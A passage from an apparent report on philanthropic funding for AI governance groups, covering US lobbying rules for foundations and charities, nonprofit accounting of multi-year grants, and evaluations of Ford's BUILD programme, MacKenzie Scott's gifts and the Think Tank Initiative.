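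Core funding reduces this influence but doesn't end it. The funder still chooses whom to support, and a director who wants a renewal will think about what the funder likes.

### What American law says about lobbying

Whether a grant is core or project funding also affects lobbying by policy groups. Private foundations and public charities are both tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company, while a public charity usually has many sources. Public charities may lobby within limits, but private foundations avoid lobbying because they have to pay a tax on any money they spend on it.

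Private foundations can still fund charities that lobby. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a general support grant to a public charity is not taxable unless the foundation earmarks it for lobbying. In a 2004 letter, the IRS, the American tax agency, defined earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the charity will use the grant for lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms that without such an agreement, the foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. Ford applies this rule openly, and the title page of the BUILD evaluation by Dwyer-Voss and colleagues states that recipients may use general support for lobbying "as permitted by law".

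The charity's own lobbying limit depends on its size. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a test under section 501(h) of the tax code that most public charities can choose. It lets a charity spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. If all $2.6 million of the example organisation's spending counts, its limit is $280,000. It would owe a 25% tax on anything above that, and could lose its tax exemption if it overspent heavily across four years. Political Law Briefing (2026) adds that no more than a quarter of the limit, here $70,000, may go on grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to press legislators. A charity that doesn't choose this test must keep its lobbying to an "insubstantial" part of its work, which is a much vaguer limit.

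#### The project-grant rule

A foundation can also fund a project that includes lobbying, but its grants to the project in a given year may not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget for that year. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a project has a budget of $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying, so a foundation can safely give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, it has made a taxable expenditure of $20,000.

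The rule applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations that gave $100,000 each could therefore pay for the whole project, including its lobbying, without either owing tax. According to the IRS letter, a foundation does not need to consider where the rest of the money comes from.

For a multi-year grant, the foundation applies the test every year. The IRS's *Specific project grants* allows it to count either its actual payments that year or an equal share of the total, as long as it sticks to one method. The choice helps projects that do most of their lobbying at the end. In another of the regulation's examples, a foundation gives $300,000 to a three-year project that costs $200,000 a year, and lobbying rises from $10,000 in the first year to $100,000 in the third. The foundation pays $200,000 in the first year, which is $10,000 over the limit if it counts actual payments, but equal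 shares of $100,000 are within the limit every year.

A foundation can still owe tax on a project grant if a fast-moving bill leads the charity to lobby more than it budgeted. Suppose a project costs $100,000 a year, the charity expects to spend half of that on lobbying, and a foundation gives $40,000 a year. If the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year, the foundation owes nothing, because it had no reason to doubt the budget. But if the foundation learns of the overspending, pays the second $40,000 anyway, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment is taxable. A general support funder doesn't have to make this calculation.

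Many foundations ban lobbying in their project grants. The law doesn't require this when the recipient is a public charity, and Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) argues that the ban removes the rule's main benefit. So part of the practical difference between core and project funding comes from funders' caution rather than the law.

Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, also explains that general support must go to a whole organisation. A grant to one programme, or to a project operating under another charity's legal status, falls under the project-grant rule even if the funder calls it core support. On that reading, Packard's core support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety would count as a project grant.

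#### What counts as lobbying

Much of a think tank's work is not lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts nonpartisan research, which may take a side as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A report that recommends licensing AI developers can qualify. Trying to influence regulations, as opposed to legislation, isn't lobbying either, so a foundation can pay an organisation to press an agency over how it tests AI models.

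Groups that want to lobby without limit usually register under section 501(c)(4), for social welfare organisations. Private foundations can fund them only if the grant agreement expressly bans lobbying, according to Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations*. *Stop donating to AI safety research* therefore urges individual donors to fund these groups. It reports that the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which it calls the largest such group on the safety side, spent $310,000.

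Tax law only partly explains that contrast. Under the 501(h) test, a public charity with a $3.2 million budget could also spend $310,000 on lobbying, though the tax code and the lobbying registers define lobbying differently. One commenter on the post replied that advocacy groups with charitable status are short of money too, because most big funders dislike advocacy.

Britain and the European Union have no equivalent of these percentages. In England and Wales, a charity may campaign to change the law to further its charitable purpose, but campaigning can't become its only continuing activity. It also may not support a political party. The EU has no general charity law, so each country decides what its tax-exempt organisations may do. Groups that lobby the EU institutions must generally join a public register and disclose their funding.

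### Why a healthy organisation can show a deficit

American accounting rules can make a well-funded organisation look as if it is in trouble. An organisation normally books a multi-year grant in full when the funder commits to it, even if the money arrives over several years. Suppose a think tank spends $1 million a year and wins a three-year core grant of $3 million, its only income:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
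|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the accounts | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Spending | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Surplus or deficit | +$2 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |

The think tank has exactly enough money throughout, but a board member who sees only the second year's budget may think it is failing. (The table ignores a small discount that accountants apply to payments due in later years.)

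A project grant produces the same pattern. PwC's *The basic accounting* explains that a donor's restrictions affect where a gift appears in the accounts, not whether the recipient can record it. Accounts have separate columns for money with and without donor restrictions. If the think tank may use only $1 million of its core grant each year, the rest stays in the restricted column until the year it can be used. The unrestricted column balances every year, which makes it the better guide to the organisation's health. If the funder pays all $3 million at the start and sets no dates, the whole sum counts as unrestricted, and the swing appears in that column too.

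A condition, unlike a restriction, delays when the organisation can book the income. Journal of Accountancy's *Revenue recognition at not-for-profits* gives the example of a donor who promises $500,000 if the organisation first raises $500,000 on its own. The organisation can't book the gift until it has raised the money. But if a donor promises $100,000 a year for five years and asks only for an annual report, the organisation can book all $500,000 at once, because the condition is easy to meet. An organisation therefore books a staged grant with demanding reviews in stages, and avoids the large surplus and the deficits that follow.

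Nonprofit Accounting Basics (2021), an accounting website for nonprofits, suggests giving the board a schedule of how the organisation will use the grant over its full term. It also suggests adding two budget lines that move income into the years when the organisation will spend it. Accounting standards don't permit these lines, so the board should see the budget both with and without them.

Funders can misread the figures as well. The think tank in the table has a deficit in two of the three years, so it could meet Bridgespan's definition of frequent deficits even though its only grant was long and flexible. A funder checking whether an applicant is short of money should look at its unrestricted reserves and the dates of its promised payments as well as its annual surplus or deficit.

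### What restriction is good for

Restricting a grant to a project directs the money to the work the funder wants to support. The Carnegie Endowment works on many subjects besides AI, and a funder who cares only about AI might give it nothing if Carnegie could spend the money on any of them. Restricted grants also let funders with different aims support the same organisation. One can pay for work on catastrophic risk and another for work on AI in hiring, without either having to endorse the other's programme.

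Results are also easier to check under a project grant, because the funder can see whether the organisation published the study it promised, although the study may have had no effect on policy. A core funder has the harder task of judging the whole organisation and estimating how much its own money contributed. Flexible money also helps only if the recipient uses it well. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues, who want funders to pay far more overhead, warn that more general support doesn't necessarily make organisations stronger, because many don't know which of their capabilities matter most.

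Restricting a grant gives the funder less control than it appears to when the organisation has other money. Suppose a think tank planned to spend $200,000 of its unrestricted income on export controls work, and a funder then gives it $200,000 for that work. The think tank can spend the grant as agreed and move its own $200,000 to another project, which the grant has in effect paid for. An organisation funded entirely by project grants has no unrestricted money to move, so restriction constrains small, new groups far more than well-endowed institutes.

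## What do studies of large, flexible grants to nonprofits show?

Two American donors, the Ford Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, have given large, flexible grants to hundreds of nonprofits, and researchers have followed the recipients for several years. Ford gave through its BUILD programme, while Scott made one-off gifts. Neither set out to fund AI governance, but both supported many advocacy groups that have the same worries about renewal, overhead and hiring as AI governance organisations. Most recipients in both studies said they had become stronger, but it is much harder to say how much of that was due to the money.

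### How BUILD worked

Ford's BUILD programme (Building Institutions and Networks) grew out of a review of Ford's own grants, its director says in *What Ford’s $2B trust-based initiative can teach fundraisers today* (Alcega, 2025). Ford had found that it was mostly making two-year project grants, even to organisations it had long supported. From 2016, it gave some of these organisations five-year grants instead. The budget for a BUILD grant had only two lines, general support and institutional strengthening. Ford also offered training and meetings with other grantees, and asked organisations to begin with a guided review of their own weaknesses.

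Ford's staff nominated organisations for BUILD from among existing grantees, typically choosing ones with strong leadership and a good record. Organisations couldn't apply. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) reports that grants ranged from $300,000 to $13 million, and three quarters were between $1 million and $4 million. For the median organisation in the later evaluation, BUILD paid for 18% of the annual budget, so most recipients had substantial other income.

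The Ford Foundation's web page on BUILD lists total grants of $1.85 million to more than 560 organisations. This must be a typo for $1.85 billion, since $1.85 million would average about $3,300 per organisation. According to the same page, Ford's board set aside $2 billion over 12 years. *The Ford Foundation’s top BUILD grantees* (Si, 2025) counted $1.4 billion in grants by July 2025.

### What BUILD's grantees reported

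Ford hired the consultancy NIRAS to evaluate the programme from 2018. The consultants started about two years after the first grants and had no baseline, so they had to rely partly on grantees' memories of what their organisations were like before. Their second evaluation, by Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, covers 289 organisations whose first BUILD grants dated from 2016 to 2019. The evaluators surveyed all 289, of which 110 (38%) completed the survey. They also interviewed leaders of 27 organisations and held four focus groups. In total, 160 organisations took part in some way. A few of these work on technology policy, such as Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, but the evaluation gives no separate results for them.

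The survey asked how much BUILD had contributed to an organisation's ability to achieve "mission impact", meaning observable changes for people, institutions, laws or policies. Of those who replied, 83% answered "to a large extent", 13% "to a small extent" and 1% not at all, while 3% said it was too early to tell.

Some grantees did work that project grants make difficult. Fundar, a Mexican research and advocacy group, used BUILD money to support the families of 43 students abducted in 2014, although it had never worked in that area. The Initiative for Strategic Litigation in Africa had trained a first group of lawyers by 2021, and by 2024 its network had identified 42 women's rights cases to pursue in five countries.

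American organisations were under-represented among the replies and were less enthusiastic than those in Africa, Asia and Latin America (74% against 91% for "to a large extent"). Weighting the replies to match the real mix of grantees would lower the 83% only to about 81%. The missing replies are a bigger problem, because the 83% represents 91 organisations, or 31% of the 289, and it is unknown how those that didn't reply would have answered.

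| Grantees' answers | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD helped secure new funding | 70% | 76% |
| BUILD helped persuade other funders to give longer or more flexible grants | 53% | 54% |
| BUILD had no negative effects on finances | about 50% | 15% |
| Unclear future funding disrupted planning | 25% | 38% |
| Growth paid for by BUILD was not sustainable after the grant | 16% | 30% |

Dwyer-Voss and colleagues also report that the share of grantees crediting BUILD with a large contribution to their impact rose from 70% in 2021 to 83% in 2024, and take this as a sign that impact needs time. The increase looks doubtful, because some of it may come from a change in the question. Bisiaux and colleagues report that the 70% came from a question about BUILD's support for institutional strengthening, and that another 21% chose a middle answer, "to some extent". The published 2024 results have no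 middle answer.

The other claim is that 85% of grantees considered themselves more financially resilient than before BUILD, up from 76% in 2021. In the earlier evaluation, the 2021 figure is 83% for all grantees and 76% for those in the Global South. If the earlier evaluation is right, the overall figure rose by only two percentage points in three years.

### What happened to reserves

The evaluators could get usable financial accounts, which are better evidence than opinions, for only 22 organisations. Reserves grew in 17 of these and shrank in five. At the end of the period, the median organisation had enough reserves to cover 10.4 months of spending. Before BUILD, Ford had found that 40% of its grantees had enough for less than three months, so this looks like a big improvement.

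Most of the difference was probably there from the start. The 22 organisations finished with an average of 10.6 months of reserves, after an average increase of 4 months, so they must have started with about 6.6. The median increase was only 0.9 months. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues also give a median increase of 3.7 months over a five-year grant, but this is a projection, calculated by multiplying the organisations' median yearly change (0.73 months) by five.

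Reserves can grow a lot in dollars while months of cover barely change, because spending may grow too. An organisation that doubles both has as many months of cover as before. Among the 17 organisations whose reserves grew, the average increase was 2.1 times the size of the BUILD grant, so the grant alone can't explain it, even if they saved all of it. BUILD may have helped them raise more from others, but many American social justice groups also received a surge of donations in 2020, after the Black Lives Matter protests. The evaluators say they don't know what else affected reserves.

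The 2022 evaluation had accounts from 37 organisations, all of which could cover at least four months of spending. The organisations had volunteered their accounts, and Bisiaux and colleagues acknowledge that financially healthy ones were probably more willing to do so. The evaluators also measured all the cash an organisation held instead of its reserves, so their figures are not comparable with the later ones.

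### Trouble near the end of the grants

In 2024, 85% of grantees reported at least one negative effect on their finances that was at least partly due to BUILD. The same percentage said they were more resilient than before, so many must have given both answers. Besides the two problems in the table, 19% said they had become more dependent on Ford, and 13% said other funders had pulled back because BUILD grantees seemed to have enough money.

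Ford aimed to tell grantees about future funding at least a year before a grant ended. But in early 2024, 56% of the organisations whose 2019 grants were due to end that year still hadn't been told. ROC United, which campaigns for restaurant workers, relied on BUILD for about 20% of its budget. Its former president told the evaluators that the uncertainty made it very hard to set a budget or decide whether to hire. Fern, an environmental group, knew early that it would get no more BUILD money, and its finance manager said this helped. Fern also had a smaller share of its budget to replace, at 10% to 15%.

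Some organisations started cutting back on BUILD-funded work in the third year because they expected the money to end, so the last two years of their five-year grants did much less good than they could have. Bisiaux and colleagues had reported this in 2022 and urged Ford to communicate earlier, but the share of grantees with disrupted plans still rose. Grantees' relations with Ford's staff also worsened. The share who said their programme officer had a large positive influence on them fell from 83% in 2019 to 61% in 2024.

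Survey results therefore depend heavily on timing. In 2021, when many of these organisations were in the middle of a grant, half reported no financial harm. A funder that evaluated its grants only at that stage would miss most of the problems.

### Second grants and the end of BUILD

Some organisations received a second five-year grant. They told the evaluators that they had spent the first largely on internal systems, such as human resources and governance, and that the second let them put more into strategy and programmes. Several said they would have had to lay off staff without the second grant.

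| Position after the first grant | Organisations | BUILD contributed to impact "to a large extent" | More financially resilient than before BUILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second BUILD grant | 32 | 91% | 88% |
| Other Ford money | 25 | 84% | 84% |
| Still waiting to hear | 26 | 77% | 88% |

The second grants made no visible difference to financial resilience. The gap in reported impact is small for groups of this size, and would disappear if four more of the 26 waiting organisations had answered "to a large extent". Ford's staff may also have given second grants to the organisations that were already doing best. The evaluators could not check this, because Ford had no common criteria for second grants and had not clearly documented its reasons for awarding them.

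The Ford Foundation reports on its web page that some organisations without a second grant lost some of their resilience, and that those that got no further money lost more. This is plausible, but only five survey respondents knew they would get nothing more from Ford, which was too few for the evaluators to analyse.

In November 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025) reported that Ford had ended BUILD as a new president, Heather Gerken, was about to take over. *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* (Root, 2025) explains that the outgoing president, Darren Walker, wanted to give Gerken a clean slate. Ford said it would still pay the $130 million it had committed through 2026 and would make flexible support part of most of its grants. According to Alcega, the share of Ford's other grants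 that were both flexible and multi-year had already risen from 37% in 2016 to nearly 80% in 2025.

None of these reasons suggests that Ford thought BUILD had failed. Its grantees may still be worse off, because a flexible multi-year grant can be shorter than five years and may include no money for institutional strengthening. Organisations that had already moved from BUILD to other Ford grants told the evaluators about this problem. One had gone back to managing several grants at once, which took more staff time.

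Ford also ended the evaluation after the first of two planned waves of data collection, citing the clarity of the findings and its coming change of leadership. The second wave could have shown how organisations fared after their money ran out, which is what a funder considering a similar programme would most want to know.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

Scott's gifts carry fewer restrictions than Ford's. They have no spending deadline and few or no reporting requirements, and many came as a surprise. By early 2025, she had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations.

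The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors and studies their work, followed the recipients for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues), draws on a mid-2024 survey of recipients and on American tax filings from 2019 to 2023. Of the 1,894 organisations surveyed, 813 (43%) replied. The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. The organisations were fairly large, with a median budget of about $7 million and 50 staff.

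The Center has a conflict of interest because Scott also gave it $10 million. It says it paid for the study with other donors' money, and it left itself out of the survey. Ford was one of those donors, and a director of BUILD sat on the study's advisory group. These ties are a reason to be careful with the report's enthusiastic conclusions, but not to doubt its survey counts or tax data.

Seventy per cent of recipients said the gift had strengthened or would strengthen their ability to achieve their mission significantly, and another 23% said moderately. About two thirds had used the money to hire staff, typically two people. Nearly 40% of leaders planned to stay in their jobs longer because of the gift, which matters to small organisations that depend heavily on their director. Only 2% of recipients reported a major problem with receiving or using the money.

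#### The comparison with similar nonprofits

The study's main advantage over the BUILD evaluations is a comparison group. The Center matched recipients with nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and sources of income but no gift from Scott. Two years after their gifts, the median recipient had increased its spending by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% in the other group. Recipients had also raised their spending on fundraising by 40%, while the other group's hardly changed. They also held twice as many months of reserves.

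Much of the difference in reserves two years after the gift may just be money that recipients hadn't spent yet. A gift worth 77% of a year's budget covers about nine months of spending, so an organisation with six months of reserves would have 15 months on the day the gift arrived. Still, recipients could have spent the money faster, so the figures count against the fear that nonprofits will rush through a large gift.

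The groups are also not closely matched. The Center counted recipients' years from the date of each gift, but used 2020 to 2023 for the whole comparison group. An organisation that received its gift in 2020 therefore has a starting point of 2019, before the pandemic, while the comparison group starts in 2020, during it. The spending figures aren't adjusted for inflation. The Center also had filings for 1,087 recipients from the year before the gift, but for only 512 from two years after, so the starting and ending medians describe different sets of organisations. Those 512 must have received their gifts in about 2020 or 2021, since the data stop in 2023.

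Scott's advisers also looked for stable finances, evidence of results and experienced leaders. Matching on budget, field and income can't account for most of these qualities, so recipients might have grown faster than similar organisations even without her money.

### Did recipients face a funding cliff?

Other funders have doubted Scott's approach from early on. Beasley (2023), in *Some funders skeptical of MacKenzie Scott's philanthropic giving style*, reported that they worried about what would happen when the money ran out and whether small, new or grassroots groups could manage such sums. Some thought recipients might lose their "hustle".

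Smith Arrillaga and colleagues surveyed 243 foundation leaders in late 2024. Of these, 62% named the risk of a funding cliff as a drawback of Scott's approach, 53% named the risk that other funders would think recipients no longer needed money, and 36% named recipients' inability to handle gifts of that size. One leader said, "I’ve seen many organizations killed by the large gift."

The recipients' answers were much more reassuring:

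- Only 7% expected a lot of difficulty in covering the continuing costs of work that the gift had started. Another 21% expected some difficulty, 16% a little and 38% none. The rest were unsure or had no such costs.
- Half said the gift had made fundraising easier, and 13% said it had made it harder.
- Seven per cent said a funder had explicitly told them it was stopping its support because of Scott's gift. Among the foundation leaders, 16% said a Scott gift would make them less likely to fund an organisation.
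- Organisations with budgets under $2.8 million reported no more trouble than larger ones. This is the most relevant result for AI governance, where many groups are small.

The survey is good evidence that large gifts seldom cause immediate chaos. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the money runs out, because only 15% of recipients had spent their whole gift by mid-2024. Even those that received gifts in 2020 had spent a median of only 60%. On this question, the survey mostly recorded leaders' expectations, and organisations that had already closed could not reply.

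Scott's recipients seem to have had an easier time than BUILD's, perhaps partly because of how the grants were designed. BUILD grants had a fixed end date but could be renewed, so organisations waited for Ford's decision and some held back on spending. Scott's recipients had no prospect of renewal and could choose how fast to spend. Nearly 60% planned to spend the money over two to five years, and 36% over six or more. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys asked different questions and BUILD's grantees were closer to the end of their money. But it suggests that a funder who doesn't intend to renew should say so at the start and let the recipient spread the money out.

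### What neither study can separate

Both donors chose organisations that already looked strong, so some of the later success would probably have happened without the grants. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the same money would affect an average nonprofit, and a worse one for a new organisation with no track record.

Most of the evidence also consists of leaders' opinions about money they had received, and leaders have reasons to praise a funder. In the BUILD survey, the 26 responding organisations still waiting to hear whether Ford would give them more were less positive about BUILD's impact than those with a second grant, and grantees reported plenty of problems, so flattery doesn't explain everything. But even an honest director can't easily know what would have happened without the grant. A group that helped to pass a law usually worked alongside dozens of others, and its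 director may overrate the role of the group and of one funder's money.

Besides grantees' own accounts, the BUILD evaluators checked news stories, government reports and other evaluations, and for the 2022 report they also interviewed some grantees' partners. These sources help to confirm that events happened, but they can't show that BUILD caused them. The Scott study relies even more on what recipients say. Nearly 70% of recipients were collecting some information on the effects of the gift, but the most common method was to count the people they served, and only 2% were running a randomised trial.

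Finally, like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's appointments of scientists, the grants differed from ordinary ones in several ways at once. They were larger, longer and more flexible. BUILD also provided training, advice and money for institutional strengthening. Scott's gifts brought prestige, and 61% of recipients used theirs to show other funders that they were credible. The studies can't show which of these features mattered most, so a funder can't learn from them whether to lengthen its project grants, make its one-year grants flexible or give more.

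Bisiaux and colleagues concluded from grantees' accounts that flexibility mattered more than grant size. The later survey gives some evidence against this. Among organisations that relied on BUILD for more than 30% of their budget, 97% reported that it made a large contribution to their impact, compared with 78% of those that relied on it less. But the more reliant organisations were also more likely to be in countries where flexible money is scarce, so the survey doesn't settle the question either.

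BUILD's grantees are the closer match to AI governance organisations in size, with a median budget of about $2.3 million when they received their grants. But they ranged from film funds to shack dwellers' associations, and few did policy research. The Think Tank Initiative, which gave core funding to policy research institutes, is a closer match in that respect. BUILD's grantees also had many other funders, so an AI governance organisation that gets most of its money from one foundation could lose a much larger share of its income when a grant ends.

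### What would a better test look like?

Ford could have had a comparison group for BUILD, although Dwyer-Voss and colleagues state that "there is no, and can be no, control group". Ford brought organisations into the programme in stages between 2016 and 2019. If it had collected accounts and staffing records from all of them from 2016 onwards, it could have compared those already on BUILD grants with those that hadn't started yet. The two groups would still have differed somewhat, since Ford chose who went first, but all the organisations would have passed the same selection.

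The Center's study left out the 361 grants that Scott made through an open call in 2024. If the organisers kept applicants' scores, researchers could compare organisations that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, which should be very similar apart from the money. This would test the effect of getting a large gift, but it couldn't separate the effect of the gift's size from that of its flexibility.

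To separate the features, a funder would have to vary them deliberately. Suppose it chose 120 organisations that all deserved support and gave each one $600,000 over three years. A lottery would decide whether an organisation got a single three-year grant or three one-year grants, and a second lottery would decide whether the money was core or project funding. That makes four groups of 30:

| | Core funding | Project funding |
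|---|---|---|
| **One three-year grant** | 30 organisations | 30 organisations |
| **Three one-year grants** | 30 organisations | 30 organisations |

Every organisation would get the same amount, so grant size couldn't explain any difference. The one-year grants would need real reviews that some organisations might fail; otherwise they wouldn't create the uncertainty the test is meant to measure. An organisation that failed would still count in its original group, because dropping the weakest organisations would make the one-year groups look better.

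The funder would decide in advance what to measure. Staff departures, reserves and hours spent on fundraising are fairly easy to count. The quality of the work is harder to measure, but officials could rate reports without knowing how they were funded. The study should continue for at least two years after the last payment, because BUILD's problems grew towards the end of its grants.

With 120 organisations, the test could detect only large effects. For example, if half the organisations on one-year grants kept all their senior staff for three years, about 75% of those on three-year grants would have to do so for the funder to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level). Ford and Scott each funded more than enough organisations for such a test. AI governance probably has too few that are similar enough, so several funders would have to run the test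 together or include groups from neighbouring fields such as digital rights. The grants would cost $72 million, although a funder that planned to make them anyway would pay extra only for the research.

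## What did ten years of core funding do for policy research institutes?

The Think Tank Initiative is the closest large test of core funding for organisations like those in AI governance, because all its grantees did policy research. It ran from 2008 to 2019, and in its second phase it supported 43 think tanks in 20 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Six donors contributed CAD 212 million, or about US$190 million. The Hewlett Foundation gave the most (CAD 87 million), followed by the Gates Foundation (CAD 44 million). The other donors were the British, Norwegian and Dutch governments and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public research funder that also managed the programme.

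Most of the support was core funding. Young, Hauck and Engel (2013), in *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*, put the average first-phase grant at about a quarter of an institute's annual budget, though the share ranged from 10% to more than 80%. Christoplos, Pain and colleagues (2019), in *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)*, list second-phase grants that add up to about CAD 58 million, or CAD 1.4 million per institute over roughly five years. Donors contributed CAD 98 million to that phase, so as much as 40% may have gone to advisers, training, joint projects and administration.

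### How the evaluators worked

Christoplos and colleagues followed the second phase as it happened. They chose 13 institutes for close study and interviewed their staff in three rounds over three years. They also interviewed the directors of all 43 institutes, the IDRC programme officers who advised them, and 37 outside observers. In addition, they wrote 20 case studies of particular pieces of work. For each change, they asked whether the programme had plausibly contributed to it alongside leadership, politics and other funders. This approach suits a programme that lets every institute choose its own direction, but it can't show how large the programme's effect was. IDRC's monitoring data were also too weak to serve as a baseline.

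There was no comparison group. Taylor, who managed the programme, recalls in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (2022) that the funders discussed one at length but thought it unrealistic to study applicants they had turned down. It may have been more realistic than they thought, since Young and colleagues visited several rejected applicants for the first evaluation and found their staff very willing to talk. Getting years of accounts and staffing records from them would have been harder, but the funders could have paid for these.

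The programme had one outside measure, a survey asking policymakers and other users of research what they thought of the institutes. Its results for the 13 institutes didn't match the evaluators' view of which had improved. Christoplos and colleagues suggest that respondents relied on old impressions and had different ideas of quality. They may be right, but they also acknowledge relying heavily on what the institutes said about themselves, so their findings on research quality and influence warrant some caution.

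### Four paths

Christoplos and colleagues sorted 40 of the 43 institutes into four groups. Half had either transformed themselves or grown quickly, a third had consolidated, and the remaining group, about one in six, had only survived.

| Path | The institute by the end | Main use of core funding |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | A very different organisation, with more staff, income and research; often a start-up or an institute recovering from near collapse | Hiring enough good researchers to widen its work |
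| Accelerated growth | Strong from the start, and now more influential | Developing existing research, communications and policy work |
| Consolidation | Fairly secure, but without visible change | Strengthening finances, offices and internal systems |
| Survival | Still struggling, often in hostile conditions | Keeping a minimum of staff and credible research |

The evaluators kept most of these classifications anonymous, but institutes that fit them are fairly easy to find. Initiative prospective agricole et rurale (IPAR), which studies farming and land in Senegal, looks like a transformation. It had only just registered when it joined the programme, and it used the support to write a strategy, recruit staff and sort out its offices and procedures, according to IDRC's *Positioning think tanks for policy influence*. The programme's share of its funding fell from 70% to 12%. If the grant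 stayed the same size, IPAR's budget must have grown almost sixfold through funding from other sources. The Senegalese government later used its research in talks with farmers about agricultural subsidies. IDRC had every reason to pick a success, so IPAR's results show what was possible but may not be typical.

The Institute of Policy Studies of Sri Lanka seems to have used core funding to consolidate. It already had an endowment, and core funding let it leave this untouched for a decade. By the end, the endowment was large enough to cover all its core operating costs. IDRC's rules prohibited institutes without an endowment from using the grants to create one, so they would have had to save other income instead. One grantee told Christoplos and colleagues that it regretted not doing so from the start.

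### What worked inside the institutes

Christoplos and colleagues concluded that the core grant had the greatest effect, mainly because it helped institutes attract and keep good researchers. Young and colleagues found that the average institute's research staff grew from 17 to 23 during the first phase, although numbers fell by 8% in West Africa. Institutes used the money for higher salaries, longer contracts, doctoral training and better offices. Some reported that air conditioning and free tea improved morale. The Ethiopian Development Research Institute sent promising junior staff abroad for degrees. They stayed at the institute after returning, despite low pay, because they could choose what to research.

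Core money also made some projects possible. The Centre for Budget and Governance Accountability in Delhi wanted to study how Indian states fund their schools. A children's charity gave it 2 million rupees for the first study, and the centre added about the same amount from its core grant. Christoplos and colleagues doubt the centre could have done the work with the charity's money alone. The core grant was thus subsidising a project funder, as with the unpaid overhead described earlier, but the centre gained a database it could reuse. The charity then paid 75% to 80% of the cost of the second study.

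The programme officers' advice came next in importance. The officers discussed strategy, budgets and governance with directors, and in some cases helped to settle internal conflicts. Directors of small think tanks have few people to talk to about such things, and one said they would miss these conversations most. But all the institutes had both an adviser and a grant, so the evaluators could not measure what the advice would have achieved without the money.

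Separate training had mixed results. When Christoplos and colleagues asked about it, several directors couldn't remember whether they had sent anyone. In Latin America, a network of 11 grantees designed seven training modules in 2016, but members' needs differed so much that the network was largely inactive two years later. An African project on raising and managing money went better, apparently because a consultant kept advising the participants as they made their plans, though the evaluators couldn't trace any new income to the project.

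### Influence on policy

Policy influence was much harder to trace. Christoplos and colleagues classified the results of 19 case studies. Only two had directly influenced policy, and five had had no influence so far. Of the other 12, six contributed to continuing policy debates, two raised awareness, two supplied evidence to campaigners, and two mainly raised doubts about whether evidence would matter.

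Even the clearest successes are hard to credit to the grants. Before Paraguay's parliament debated the 2016 budget, a think tank called CADEP published an article on the risks of rising public debt. Members of parliament asked CADEP to explain the figures, and then rejected the government's proposal. A finance ministry official at the time later said the analysis had helped change the government's strategy. The programme had paid for the journal that carried the article and helped CADEP improve its communications. But the article's author was a former finance minister with a strong reputation, and Christoplos and colleagues thought CADEP would most likely have acted without the programme.

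Core funding probably made more difference to FUSADES, a think tank in El Salvador that had been close to a series of right-wing governments. It lost access to ministers when the left won power in 2009. With the programme's support, it looked for allies and learned to address the public directly. In 2016 it joined a broad campaign against a government pension bill, and the following year parliament unanimously passed a version that met the campaign's main demands. Workers, retirees and businesses had also opposed the original bill, so FUSADES can claim only part of the credit.

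Because of these difficulties, Christoplos and colleagues mostly judged institutes on their "positioning", or whether they had the reputation, staff and contacts to take part in policy debates. That is reasonable, since a think tank may spend years preparing for one useful conversation with a minister. But it is a lower standard than changing policy, which a well-positioned institute may never do.

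### The first evaluation and what changed after it

Young and colleagues had been far more confident about influence in 2013. They collected 65 "stories of change" from 31 of the 49 institutes then in the programme, and about half of the stories described a change in policy. The team checked many stories on visits to 17 institutes in eight countries. However, institutes chose which stories to send, and 18 sent none.

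The same report repeats a consultancy's estimate for the Indian Institute of Dalit Studies, which works on caste discrimination. The institute had spent US$250,000 of staff time helping to shape anti-discrimination rules for universities, and the consultancy thought this could raise graduates' lifetime earnings by US$2.3 billion, or about $9,200 for every dollar spent. (The report gives the ratio both as 9,000 to 1 and as 9,000%, which differ by a factor of 100.) Any such figure depends on how much credit the institute deserves for the rules, which the later evaluation suggests is very hard to establish.

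Young and colleagues recommended that institutes keep their core grants for the planned ten years unless they made too little progress. They also wanted more staff in the regions, simpler monitoring and much more effort to persuade other donors to support think tanks. In its reply, published by On Think Tanks as *The external evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative* (2013), the programme promised to simplify monitoring, share lessons more widely, promote collaboration and find better ways to study research quality.

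For the second phase, institutes had to reapply and set explicit goals for the next five years. IDRC organised more training within each region, and the new evaluators produced interim reports so that the programme could adjust during the phase. But regional training was still too general, because even institutes in the same region had very different needs. Taylor acknowledges that the monitoring data and the outside evaluation were never well integrated.

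### What happened to their income

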